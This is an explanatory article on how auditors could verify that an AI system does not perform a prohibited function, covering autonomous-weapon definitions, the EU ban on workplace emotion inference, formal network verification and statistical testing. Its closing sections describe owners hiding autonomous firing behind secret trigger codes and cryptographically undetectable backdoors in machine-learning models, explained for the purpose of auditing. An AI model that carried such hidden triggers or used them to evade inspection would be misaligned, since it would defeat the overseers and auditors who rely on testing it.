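# Verifying whether an AI system performs a prohibited function

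## What verification asks of an AI system

Verification means gathering and analyzing information to judge whether a party keeps its obligations. The word comes from arms control, where inspectors count missiles or take samples at chemical plants and compare what they find with what a state has declared. Lawmakers now also write rules about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do, and diplomats are trying to. The European Union's AI Act bars employers from using AI to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical and safety purposes. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about weapons that choose their own targets. A prohibited function is something that a rule forbids a system to do. An auditor is a person or body outside the developer and the operator who has to judge whether the system performs a prohibited function.

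Verifying a prohibited function is difficult because the auditor has to check a behaviour rather than an object such as a missile. Two machines built from the same parts can behave differently because of one file in memory.

### Two meanings of the word

United Nations bodies use the definition above. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adopts it and warns that computer scientists use "verification" to mean analyzing whether software behaves as expected. In the strictest version, called formal verification, they specify mathematically what a program must and must not do, and then prove that the program complies on every possible input.

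A formal proof shows that a program meets a specification, whereas verification in the arms-control sense means judging a party that may be lying, using evidence it may have arranged. Suppose an engineer proves that a program never fires a weapon without an operator's command. The proof is very useful to an auditor who knows that the weapon runs that program, but almost useless if the auditor has only the owner's word for it.

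### How much is enough

Arms controllers have long accepted less than certainty in verification. On 15 December 1987, Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles opened in 1981, gave a speech on the standard verification should meet. The United States and the Soviet Union had just signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of their missiles, and the Senate was about to debate whether compliance could be verified. Nitze said that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the verification regime must detect the violation in time to respond. He added that the prospect of detection also deters violations. The text of his speech is preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

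The treaty gave each side the right to count the other's missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor a plant that could have built more. Nitze conceded that the Soviets could still hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against that, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But he argued that a hidden missile was of little use because the Soviets could not test it, train troops to operate it or maintain its bases without being seen. He told senators the next month that a secret force would also grow less reliable every year without flight tests (Belcher, 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). William Colby, a former director of the CIA, likewise argued that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several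 weapons", but not an effective force (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

Senator Jesse Helms disputed this, citing classified estimates that the Soviets might have up to 300 missiles more than the 650 they had declared. Still, both men were arguing about how many large objects there were, and Nitze's case rested on what those objects need around them, which is much more than software needs.

### A drone and its network

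For example, a small armed drone carries a camera, a neural network that recognises people in its images, a radio link to a human operator and a circuit that fires the weapon. Its owner declares that the drone fires only at targets the operator has chosen.

A neural network is a long calculation. A picture enters as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each point. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies some fixed rule to the sum. With a common rule, which turns negative sums into zero, the unit computes

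a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant (which engineers usually count among the weights as well). The result, a, is the unit's activation, and it goes on to the next layer. The last layer produces scores, say 0.93 for "there is a person in this part of the picture". The weights stay the same from one picture to the next. The activations are different for every picture.

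Developers set the weights by training the network, not by hand. The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. Developers then run the network on pictures in which human labellers have already marked every person, and a program measures how wrong the scores are. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that reduces it. After millions of such corrections, the scores are good. Training produces a file of numbers, with a few million for a recogniser small enough to run on a drone and hundreds of billions or more for a large language model.

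No line in that file describes a person or contains a rule about when to shoot. Mittelsteadt lists this opacity first among the obstacles to inspection and says that even the best engineers cannot decipher what training produces. Researchers have become better at interpreting weights and activations since he wrote that in 2021, but they still cannot read a network the way a programmer reads code. His other two obstacles are that AI leaves no visible mark on the machine it runs in and that states and companies guard their systems closely.

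The file is also easy to change. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished network further on a smaller set of new examples, perhaps pictures of soldiers in one army's uniform. This takes far less time and computing power than the original training. The file keeps the same size and layout, though every number in it may have changed. A software update can install these new weights on the drone. An update can also change only the ordinary program around the network that decides what to do with the network's scores.

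The permitted drone and the forbidden one may differ in that surrounding program. In the permitted version, the program draws a box around each person on the operator's screen and waits. The operator picks one and presses a button, which sends a radio message back to the drone, and the program closes the firing circuit. In the forbidden version, the program picks the box with the highest score and closes the circuit without waiting for the operator. Both versions have the same airframe, camera, radio and explosive, and quite possibly the same network weights. The difference is a few lines of code or a single value in a settings file.

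In a variant that is harder to detect, the program waits for the operator as long as the radio link holds, but makes its own choice once the link has been dead for ten seconds. A demonstration would not reveal this behavior unless someone jammed the radio.

In both forbidden versions, the drone selects targets, meaning it determines that a particular person, object or group is to be attacked. Lawyers and diplomats disagree about where target selection begins, but the broad distinction is familiar. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, separates systems that help an operator identify targets from weapons that select and attack them without further human approval.

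### Nitze's standard without missiles

A forbidden drone is harder to detect than a hidden missile was. The missile had to be flown in tests that American sensors could pick up, and it needed its own crews and bases. The drone's owner can test the recogniser openly on the permitted version, which also uses it, and the forbidden drone uses the permitted version's crews and bases. Hiding a missile also added only one weapon, whereas an update that works on one drone works on ten thousand. An entire fleet could go from compliance to violation within a day, with no build-up for anyone to notice.

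So both halves of Nitze's standard, "militarily significant" and "in time to respond", become harder to meet. But an army that has never let its drones fire on their own has reason to doubt that they will do it well, much as Nitze expected the Soviets to doubt untested missiles, and realistic trials of the whole sequence might leave traces. Simulation would replace some of those trials but perhaps not all. Mittelsteadt takes Nitze's standard as his goal but also allows for methods that fall short of it, because a would-be cheat who cannot tell how likely discovery is may decide not to cheat.

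The standard suits civilian rules less well. A few hidden missiles may not matter to the balance between two superpowers, but if an employer secretly scores the moods of a few dozen workers, the law has already failed to protect them, and detecting the violation a year later does not undo that.

### Presence and absence

An auditor can prove that a system performs a prohibited function with one good observation, such as seeing a drone fire at someone while the operator's controls lie untouched. No single observation can prove that the function is absent, because the drone has the function if it selects a target under even one combination of sensor input, settings and software version. Proving absence would mean ruling out every combination, including those with software versions that do not exist yet.

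An auditor cannot try every combination of inputs. A grey picture of 100 by 100 points, with 256 possible shades at each point, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Real cameras deliver larger pictures, many per second, and the drone may react to their order. Most of these pictures are meaningless noise, so an auditor can reasonably concentrate on scenes that might occur. This helps with accidents, but much less when an owner has hidden the function on purpose, because the owner can tie it to a scene, a radio signal or a date that no auditor would think of.

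Even the easy half of the asymmetry requires the observer to see who made the choice. A drone diving into a trench looks the same from the trench whether a person or a program picked the spot. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes what was probably the first case of autonomous drones killing people, two years earlier, when a swarm of ten came down on a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. His evidence that software chose the targets is a statement by a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, which a maker with something to hide would not have volunteered: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

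One way to argue that a prohibited function is absent is to test more pictures, but there are too many to test them all. Another is to examine how the machine is built. Mittelsteadt describes a common view among experts that an inspector needs access to all of a drone's software, since any unexamined part might contain a program that secretly controls the use of force. He accepts that states are unlikely to grant this, but replies that a drone consists of subsystems, and that the inspector can concentrate on the one that fires and trace where its commands come from. If only a message from the operator can close the circuit, it no longer matters which picture x the camera sees. The auditor still has to deal with the settings, the later versions, and limits on what the owner will let the auditor see.

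### Where the law stands

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons to verify yet. Talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its group of governmental experts adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument. Aurel Sari's post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report, which characterises such a weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. Sari points out that the word "capable" widens the scope considerably. It also changes the auditor's task, since the drone in the example might be capable of something it never does.

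The experts' texts contain very little on verification. The group entered its final year with a *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, that does not include the word. Under that draft, states should review the legality of their own weapons, review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and carry out tests with realistic simulations. They must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. States may choose to exchange their practices on legal reviews, subject to national security. The draft does not provide for declarations to other states, inspections or an outside body to receive complaints, so each state would in effect audit itself.

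The July 2026 version went further on engineering. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and that they be tested in realistic and variable environments. An auditor could use the records these requirements produce, if given access to them. The ICRC's main complaint was that the draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Neither of the two provisions the ICRC proposed to add deals with inspection.

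Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, presented the final report to a preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed its contents as the characterisation, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability, but not verification. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute, and Russia's delegate said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. If each state defines control differently, an outside auditor has no common rule to check a drone against.

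The review conference met in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on new rules. Edwards reports that the United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text. According to ABC News in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to make it binding. Because the members decide by consensus, any inspection regime they write would need the consent of the states whose weapons inspectors would want to open.

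## Defining the prohibited function

The drone's owner declares that it fires only at targets the operator has chosen. Suppose the operator draws a rectangle on a map around a trench and presses a button, and the drone flies there, finds three soldiers and kills them. An auditor with a perfect recording of this attack, including every activation in the network, could still not know whether the owner kept to the declaration, because it is unclear whether someone who marks a trench has chosen the people in it. The answer depends on the wording of the rule.

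An auditor can test only what a rule specifies, and rules on autonomous weapons leave a lot unspecified. Nearly all of them depend on the verb "select", but Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds no universally accepted account of what selecting a target involves.

### The steps of an attack

Six steps are enough to describe an attack by the drone: detecting something that stands out from the background, tracking it from one picture to the next, identifying it as a member of some category (such as an armed person), prioritising the targets if there are several, selecting one to attack, and engaging it, which means firing. Either the operator or the software can perform each step.

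Large armed forces spread target selection over many people and days. In the NATO procedure that Sari describes, staff put a possible target on a candidate list, check the intelligence behind it, confirm that it is lawful to attack, rank it against others and get a commander's approval. The troops who carry out the attack must still check that the target in front of them is the one on the list. Some candidates are dropped at each stage. Sari concludes that selection involves many decisions, and that people make some of them even when the weapon is truly autonomous, because somebody has to define what it looks for.

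### Where three definitions draw the line

The best-known definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve them before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming attacks. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so a computer cannot fill the role.

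A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Its software may detect, track and identify potential targets, prioritise the selected ones and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control of the selection. The directive therefore separates the two kinds of weapon at the fifth step.

It also limits what an operator can select. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. In the trench example, an operator who had seen the three soldiers on camera and marked them as a group would probably have selected them. An operator who marked the ground without knowing who was there would have left the selection to the drone, though the video of the killing would look the same in both cases.

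A delay between selecting a target and attacking it makes this harder. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, and an auditor would need a rule on how long a selection lasts and how far it extends. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may change.

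In 2012 the glossary defined "target selection" as the determination that a target is to be engaged. Since 2023 it has defined it as the "identification" of a target "for engagement". Semi-autonomous weapons are also allowed to identify potential targets, so only the words "for engagement" now distinguish what the machine may do from what only the operator may do. When the drone's network gives a score of 0.93 to a person in the picture, it has identified a potential target. An auditor reading the program would have to find the point where that detection stops being information for the operator and becomes an instruction to the firing circuit.

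The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, reissued 2026) also uses the words "select and engage", but explains them by what triggers the force. After a person activates the weapon, a sensor reading triggers the strike because it matches a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user does not know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. In effect, the auditor examines the last step and asks whether a person or a sensor reading triggered this particular use of force. That is easier to test because the auditor does not have to find a decision inside the software.

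The ICRC's definition also covers many more weapons. It counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, along with the automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. The directive does not apply to mines, and Sari argues that a mine selects nothing because it merely reacts to whoever steps on it. He adds that in 2018 Britain classed one of those ship guns, the Phalanx, as permitted. By his account, British diplomats reasoned that the gun detects targets using parameters a person has set but cannot detect and select them based on its "own reasoning". It is hard to think of a test for whether a weapon selects targets by its own reasoning.

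Sari himself would let "select" include identification, so for any weapon that goes on to fire, the prohibited function would begin earlier, at the third step. He cares about which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine. The Israeli Harpy flies to an area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match. Its operators choose a category of target, and the Harpy finds a specific radar within it. A missile that homes in on one particular radar does some of the same signal processing, but its crew selected that radar before launch.

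The same missile can even fall into either category, depending on how its crew uses it. Under the directive, "fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Sari notes that a missile comes closer to being autonomous if the crew widens the search area until it may attack any member of a class of targets. An inspector who took apart two missiles used in these different ways would find no difference between them, and would have to examine the firing procedures and what the crew knew at launch.

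Under the UN experts' June 2026 draft, an autonomous weapon was one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by a human operating it. Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the experts' debates, from detecting an object to classifying it in law as a military objective. When a definition requires every function, an owner can escape it by showing that the weapon lacks one. If "identify" means making the legal classification, the owner of the forbidden drone can truthfully say that the drone doesn't do this.

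### What the operator has to do

A rule that draws the line at target selection may still not tell an auditor what to look for. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) raised this objection to the first version of the directive in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for a group of scientists who favour a ban. They asked whether the operator must move a cursor onto the target's image, whether saying "Go" is enough when only one target is in view, and whether a conscious decision alone could count if an interface reads brain signals. The 2023 edition of the directive changed the definition they quoted but resolves none of these questions.

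They propose that a treaty require the operator to take one unmistakable action to select a target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. An auditor can test whether the drone ever fires before the operator has done both. They also propose a much stricter requirement, that the commander have enough information to tell combatants from noncombatants without relying on the machine's assessment, its target recognition or its preprocessing of raw data. An operator who relies on the boxes that the drone draws on the screen would fail this requirement even after taking both actions. Taken literally, it might exclude most digital video, so a treaty would have to specify how much processing is allowed.

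### Hard cases

A drone that autonomously attacks lorries also kills their drivers. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and to restrict others, for instance by limiting them to places without civilians. If "directly" refers to the target profile, meaning the kind of target the weapon is set to attack, a lorry-hunting drone would be restricted but not prohibited. An auditor could check the profile by showing the drone an empty lorry, an occupied one and a driver on foot. If the drone attacks both lorries and ignores the driver on foot, its target profile is vehicles.

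But a profile can describe people without mentioning them. Nearly every moving motorcycle has a rider, so a drone that attacks only moving motorcycles is in effect targeting people. Testing also can't show whether a system is "used" against a human. A commander who sends the lorry-hunting system after one lorry because of who is riding in it has arguably used it against a human, and only the commander's orders and reasons would show this.

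Some delegations in Geneva objected to definitions that require a weapon to perform every function itself, because a person who rubber-stamps the machine's proposals would be enough to take the weapon outside the rule. For example, an operator who approves every suggestion within two seconds has formally selected every target. Sari accepts the concern and answers it by reading "select" broadly, so that a machine that finds and matches the targets has already done much of the selecting. This probably helps a lawyer more than an auditor, who still needs to know how much human involvement is enough.

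An auditor could record how long each approval takes, how many suggestions the operator refuses and what the screen showed. The auditor could also insert wrong suggestions. An operator who catches half of such errors, each independently of the others, would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand trials, so approving ten in a row would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. But the directive does not specify what result would pass. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and according to Just Security, American diplomats described that phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

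**A system that only lists names.** Armies already use software that suggests targets but does not fire weapons. Israel's Habsora reportedly compares telephone, image and location data and passes suggestions to analysts. Such a decision-support system may do most of the selecting, but a human must act on its list before any weapon is used. The ICRC leaves these systems out of its definition, the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and Sari treats decision-support systems as a separate class. The UN experts came close to including them in August 2024, when their draft covered systems that "support the accomplishment" of identifying, selecting and engaging. They dropped the phrase that November.

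A rule that prohibited machines from selecting people as targets, without mentioning engagement, might well cover the list of names. A rule on weapons that select *and* engage targets does not, unless someone connects the list to a drone that attacks each person as their name arrives. Later drafts allow for this, since they describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components, which may be in different places. An auditor would then have to inspect the link between the list and the drone to see whether a person intervenes there, because inspecting the drone alone would show only that it follows instructions.

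Suppose the drone's software contains a complete, working version of the prohibited function, but the owner has never enabled it. The drone is autonomous under the directive's glossary because it "can" select and engage targets. It also seems semi-autonomous, because the owner intends it to engage only targets that operators select. The Department of Defense partly addresses this overlap by requiring senior approval for weapons with both modes. But it exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are *intended* to function autonomously, and an owner can always deny that intention. The UN experts' June 2026 draft classifies a weapon by what it "can" do, whatever the owner intends. But it excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, so the owner could argue that the draft doesn't cover the drone as long as the mode stays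 off.

### Function, capability, purpose and use

Whether the dormant mode breaks a rule depends on the kind of rule. A rule on function covers what the system does as its owner has set it up, so the auditor must observe the installed software, with its current settings, in realistic scenes. The dormant mode does not violate such a rule, but changing one setting would make it a violation, so the evidence quickly becomes outdated.

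A rule on capability covers what the system can do under some setting or input, or after a modest change. If a demonstration on a test range reveals a prohibited mode, the system violates the rule even if nobody ever uses that mode. Proving that no such mode exists is still hard, and someone must define which changes count as modest. Gubrud and Altmann warned that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one might take only a software switch, or new software on a drone that already has good sensors and a computer. A capability rule with no limit on changes would therefore forbid almost every armed drone. Gubrud and Altmann still wanted to ban weapons "capable of autonomous target selection and engagement", but they considered it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no such option. They therefore proposed checking how weapons are used, with sealed records of who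 ordered each attack.

Rules that prohibit a system based on its design purpose require evidence of what its makers intended. This evidence can come from specifications, contracts, target profiles, training images and interviews with engineers. A demonstration helps much less, because a drone that fires on its own due to a programming error may not have been designed to do so, and a drone built for autonomous attack breaks the rule even if it has never hit a target.

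Whether a system has broken a rule on use depends on what happened in a particular operation. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack. If so, the Altius would break a ban on the capability but not a ban on the use. Forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in 2020. A UN panel described it as having a "fire, forget and find" capability, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputed this, saying that operators control the drone. Neither that statement nor the panel's description of the drone's capability establishes who chose the targets in Libya, which only records of those attacks could show.

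### Inferring emotions at work

The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work depends on an AI system's purpose and use, so capability alone does not violate it. Article 5 of the AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, forbids companies to market AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and schools, to put them into service "for this specific purpose", or to use them that way. Systems intended for medical or safety reasons are exempt. A general-purpose model that could guess a worker's mood from a photograph is lawful under this article until somebody markets it or uses it to do that at work.

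The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, count states such as happiness, anger and shame as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. A camera that warns a driver who is nodding off therefore falls outside the ban. The recitals also exclude the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. An auditor can't always tell detection from inference by examining the network, because two networks with identical weights could output "smiling: 0.93" and "happy: 0.93" if their last units were labelled differently. The auditor has to find out how the output is used. If it goes into a weekly report on staff morale, the employer is inferring emotions even if the label is "smiling".

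In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the ban, which do not bind the courts. They limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, although the article itself does not mention biometric data. Software that judges an employee's mood from the words of an email therefore falls outside the ban. The exceptions are also narrow under the guidelines. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the safety exception to prevent theft, and general monitoring of stress or burnout does not qualify as medical.

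In one of the Commission's examples, the ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger by voice, but not from tracking its customers' anger. The same model can score either voice on a call. To tell the lawful system from the unlawful one, an auditor has to see which side of the conversation goes into the model, whether the system stores scores for employees, and who receives them. Testing the model on recorded voices would only confirm that it recognises anger, which the customer version is allowed to do.

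The table restates three phrasings as claims an auditor could check. The first is the directive's definition, read as if a treaty had banned whatever meets it.

| Legal phrasing | Observable claim | Evidence of a violation | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (Department of Defense) | After activation, some setting and sensor input make the installed software fire at a target that no operator picked out | One such firing, on a test range or in combat | Which action by the operator counts as selecting; how much modification "can" includes |
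| An autonomous weapon "designed or used to target humans directly" (ICRC) | The target profile describes people, or a commander sent the weapon to attack people whom no human had individually chosen | Target profiles, specifications and training pictures for "designed"; orders and attack records for "used" | Whether attacking an occupied vehicle is "direct" |
| AI used "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work (EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it) | The system takes in employees' faces, voices or other biometric data, and someone uses its output as a measure of their emotions, for no medical or safety reason | Input settings, stored scores and the reports that managers receive | When a detected expression becomes an inferred emotion |

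## What can be proved in theory

Suppose a treaty forbids the drone to fire at any target that its operator did not pick out. Ideally, the auditor would prove mathematically that the drone complies for every possible input. Mathematicians and computer scientists have many results about when such proofs exist. Several are discouraging, but each applies only under conditions that the drone doesn't always meet.

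### Why no detector works on every program

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always work out correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, such as firing without an operator's command. His theorem covers any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of drones that fire on their own. To find out whether a program A ever stops, they could write drone software that runs A, does nothing else until A stops, and then fires at the nearest person. That drone fires on its own only if A stops, so the detector could be used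 to decide whether any given program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI and conclude that no procedure can decide, for every model, whether it meets a given standard for its outputs. But an auditor has one particular drone to judge, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not rule out an answer in a particular case. The theorem also does not rule out a procedure that works for all programs of some restricted kind. Melo and colleagues recommend that developers restrict themselves to designs that always stop after a finite number of steps, rather than check arbitrary models afterwards.

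The drone's recogniser always stops, because it does a fixed number of multiplications and additions for each picture. The camera can deliver only finitely many different pictures, so an auditor could in principle feed in every one and look at the results. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) makes the same point about any program with limits on its running time and memory, which would include the software around the network. There are far too many pictures to do this in practice, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, which a cleverer method can sometimes reduce.

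Rice's theorem implies that any single tool for checking all weapon software must sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all. Its designers can have it reject every program it cannot prove compliant. It would then never pass a violator, but it would reject some compliant drones. Their owners would have to rewrite the software in a simpler form, which a treaty could reasonably require.

### Proofs about a single network

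Researchers have built tools that formally verify one network at a time. The user supplies the network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. The tool then tries to prove, in the notation of *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), slightly simplified:

for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The property is that every input satisfying P produces an output satisfying Q. If this is false, the tool looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but produces an output that violates Q.

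The best tools calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a unit that computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), and let P allow any x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and any x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. The sum is at least 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0 and at most 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, so the activation lies between 1.0 and 1.6. The tool works out such a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the final score. If the top of the final range is below the score at which the drone would select a target, the tool has proved the property for all the allowed inputs without trying any of them.

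These ranges tend to be too wide because the simple calculation ignores that one unit may reach its highest value only when another is at its lowest. When the result is inconclusive, the tool splits the problem in two, for instance into inputs for which a certain unit outputs zero and inputs for which it does not. It calculates narrower ranges for each half and keeps splitting until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. In the worst case the number of parts doubles with every unit, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ parts, a number with 91 digits.

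ACAS Xu is a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and each of its networks has 300 ReLU units. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that could verify properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than anything earlier tools could analyse. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. The field's annual competition now gives each tool 116 seconds per check.

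In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool in the latest competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, far more than a recogniser on a small drone would need, so network size may no longer be the auditor's main problem.

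The properties are a bigger problem, because most of those about images are very narrow. A typical one is local robustness, where the tool tries to prove that the network's answer for one picture stays the same if every brightness value can change by a small amount. In one set of problems, the permitted change is 1/255 of the full range, a single step between neighbouring shades. Robustness to larger changes is harder to prove. Kaulen trained some small image classifiers to be provably robust. One classified 57% of its test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% that the correct answer would survive every change of up to eight steps.

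Even a successful proof of this kind covers only one picture and others nearly identical to it, while the drone will fly over scenes that are in no test set. The competition also includes properties that must hold over a system's whole range of operation, but the networks involved have two to six inputs and a few thousand weights, and they control simple machines rather than process pictures.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, or reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner did so once. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a real chip rounds its results, which can change the outcome when a score is very close to the limit. An auditor would want the tool to produce a proof that a second, simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

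### No formula for a person

To prove that the drone never selects a person, an auditor would have to state that claim as P ⇒ Q, where P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. Q is easy to write, since it only requires the score for selecting a target to stay below some number. P would have to express "the picture contains a person" as a condition on thousands of brightness values. Nobody knows how to write that condition, which is why the drone uses a neural network to find people.

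This is a general difficulty with networks that process images. According to *Generate and Verify* (2020), most of the properties one would want from them cannot be formally specified. The paper works around this by adding a second network that generates pictures from a few settings. The competition has problems of this type, in which a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance and the tool checks whether another network estimates that distance correctly. The two networks together have five inputs instead of thousands, so one can write down a condition such as "a vehicle between 20 and 25 metres away". But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it would not cover soldiers crawling under foil blankets if the generator never draws them.

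*CAMUS* (2019) proposes using a simulator in the same role, so that a pedestrian is defined as whatever the simulator draws as one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead trains a second network to recognise the object. For the drone, the property would become "whenever the second network detects a person, the first does not select a target". The proof would not cover anyone the second network misses. The paper recommends training the two networks on different data to make shared errors less likely, but the auditor still has to trust a second network that nobody has verified.

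The treaty in the example avoids much of this trouble because it concerns who picked the target. Engineers can formally verify ordinary software against a specification like "The firing circuit never closes unless a message from the operator has arrived", which mentions a circuit and a message but no pixels. But no proof about messages can exclude the possibility that the operator picks the soldier on the left and the network that tracks him from picture to picture switches to the soldier on the right. A ban on weapons that target humans, such as the one the ICRC wants, however, cannot avoid the word "person".

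### What a clean test record is worth

An auditor who cannot prove the property can still test for violations. Say the drone breaks the rule in a fraction p of all situations, and the auditor tests n situations, each drawn independently from those the drone will meet. The chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate of violations that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

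(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the drone breaks the rule in fewer than 0.1% of situations. If the true rate were higher, all 3,000 tests would be clean less than 5% of the time.

A rate of 0.1% would still allow ten violations in 10,000 attacks. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million tests without a violation, and would have to start again after any software update that might affect the result. The bound also applies only to the mix of situations that the auditor sampled, so tests over summer fields provide little evidence about a drone that will fight in snow.

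Random tests are almost useless if the owner has hidden the function behind a secret trigger. Suppose the drone fires on its own only after receiving a particular 32-bit code by radio. There are about 4.3 billion such codes, so a million random tries would have only about a 0.02% chance of finding the right one. The auditor would need roughly three billion tries for an even chance. With a 64-bit code, trying every possibility at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

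The 3/n bound still holds here. A million clean tests show that fewer than about three random codes in a million set the drone off, and the true figure is one in 4.3 billion. But the owner doesn't pick codes at random. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem at a bank that buys a program for judging loan applications. Random spot checks measure the program's overall accuracy but miss rare inputs, and a dishonest vendor could secretly tell paying customers which small details to change to get their loans approved.

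### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Besides sending in random applications, the bank could search for inputs that produce odd results, or examine the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some cases even this would fail. In their definition, a developer who plants a backdoor has a classifier and a secret key. The key lets the developer change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if nobody without the key can efficiently tell this classifier from one that an honest developer trained. "Efficiently" here means in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, which excludes a search through all possible keys.

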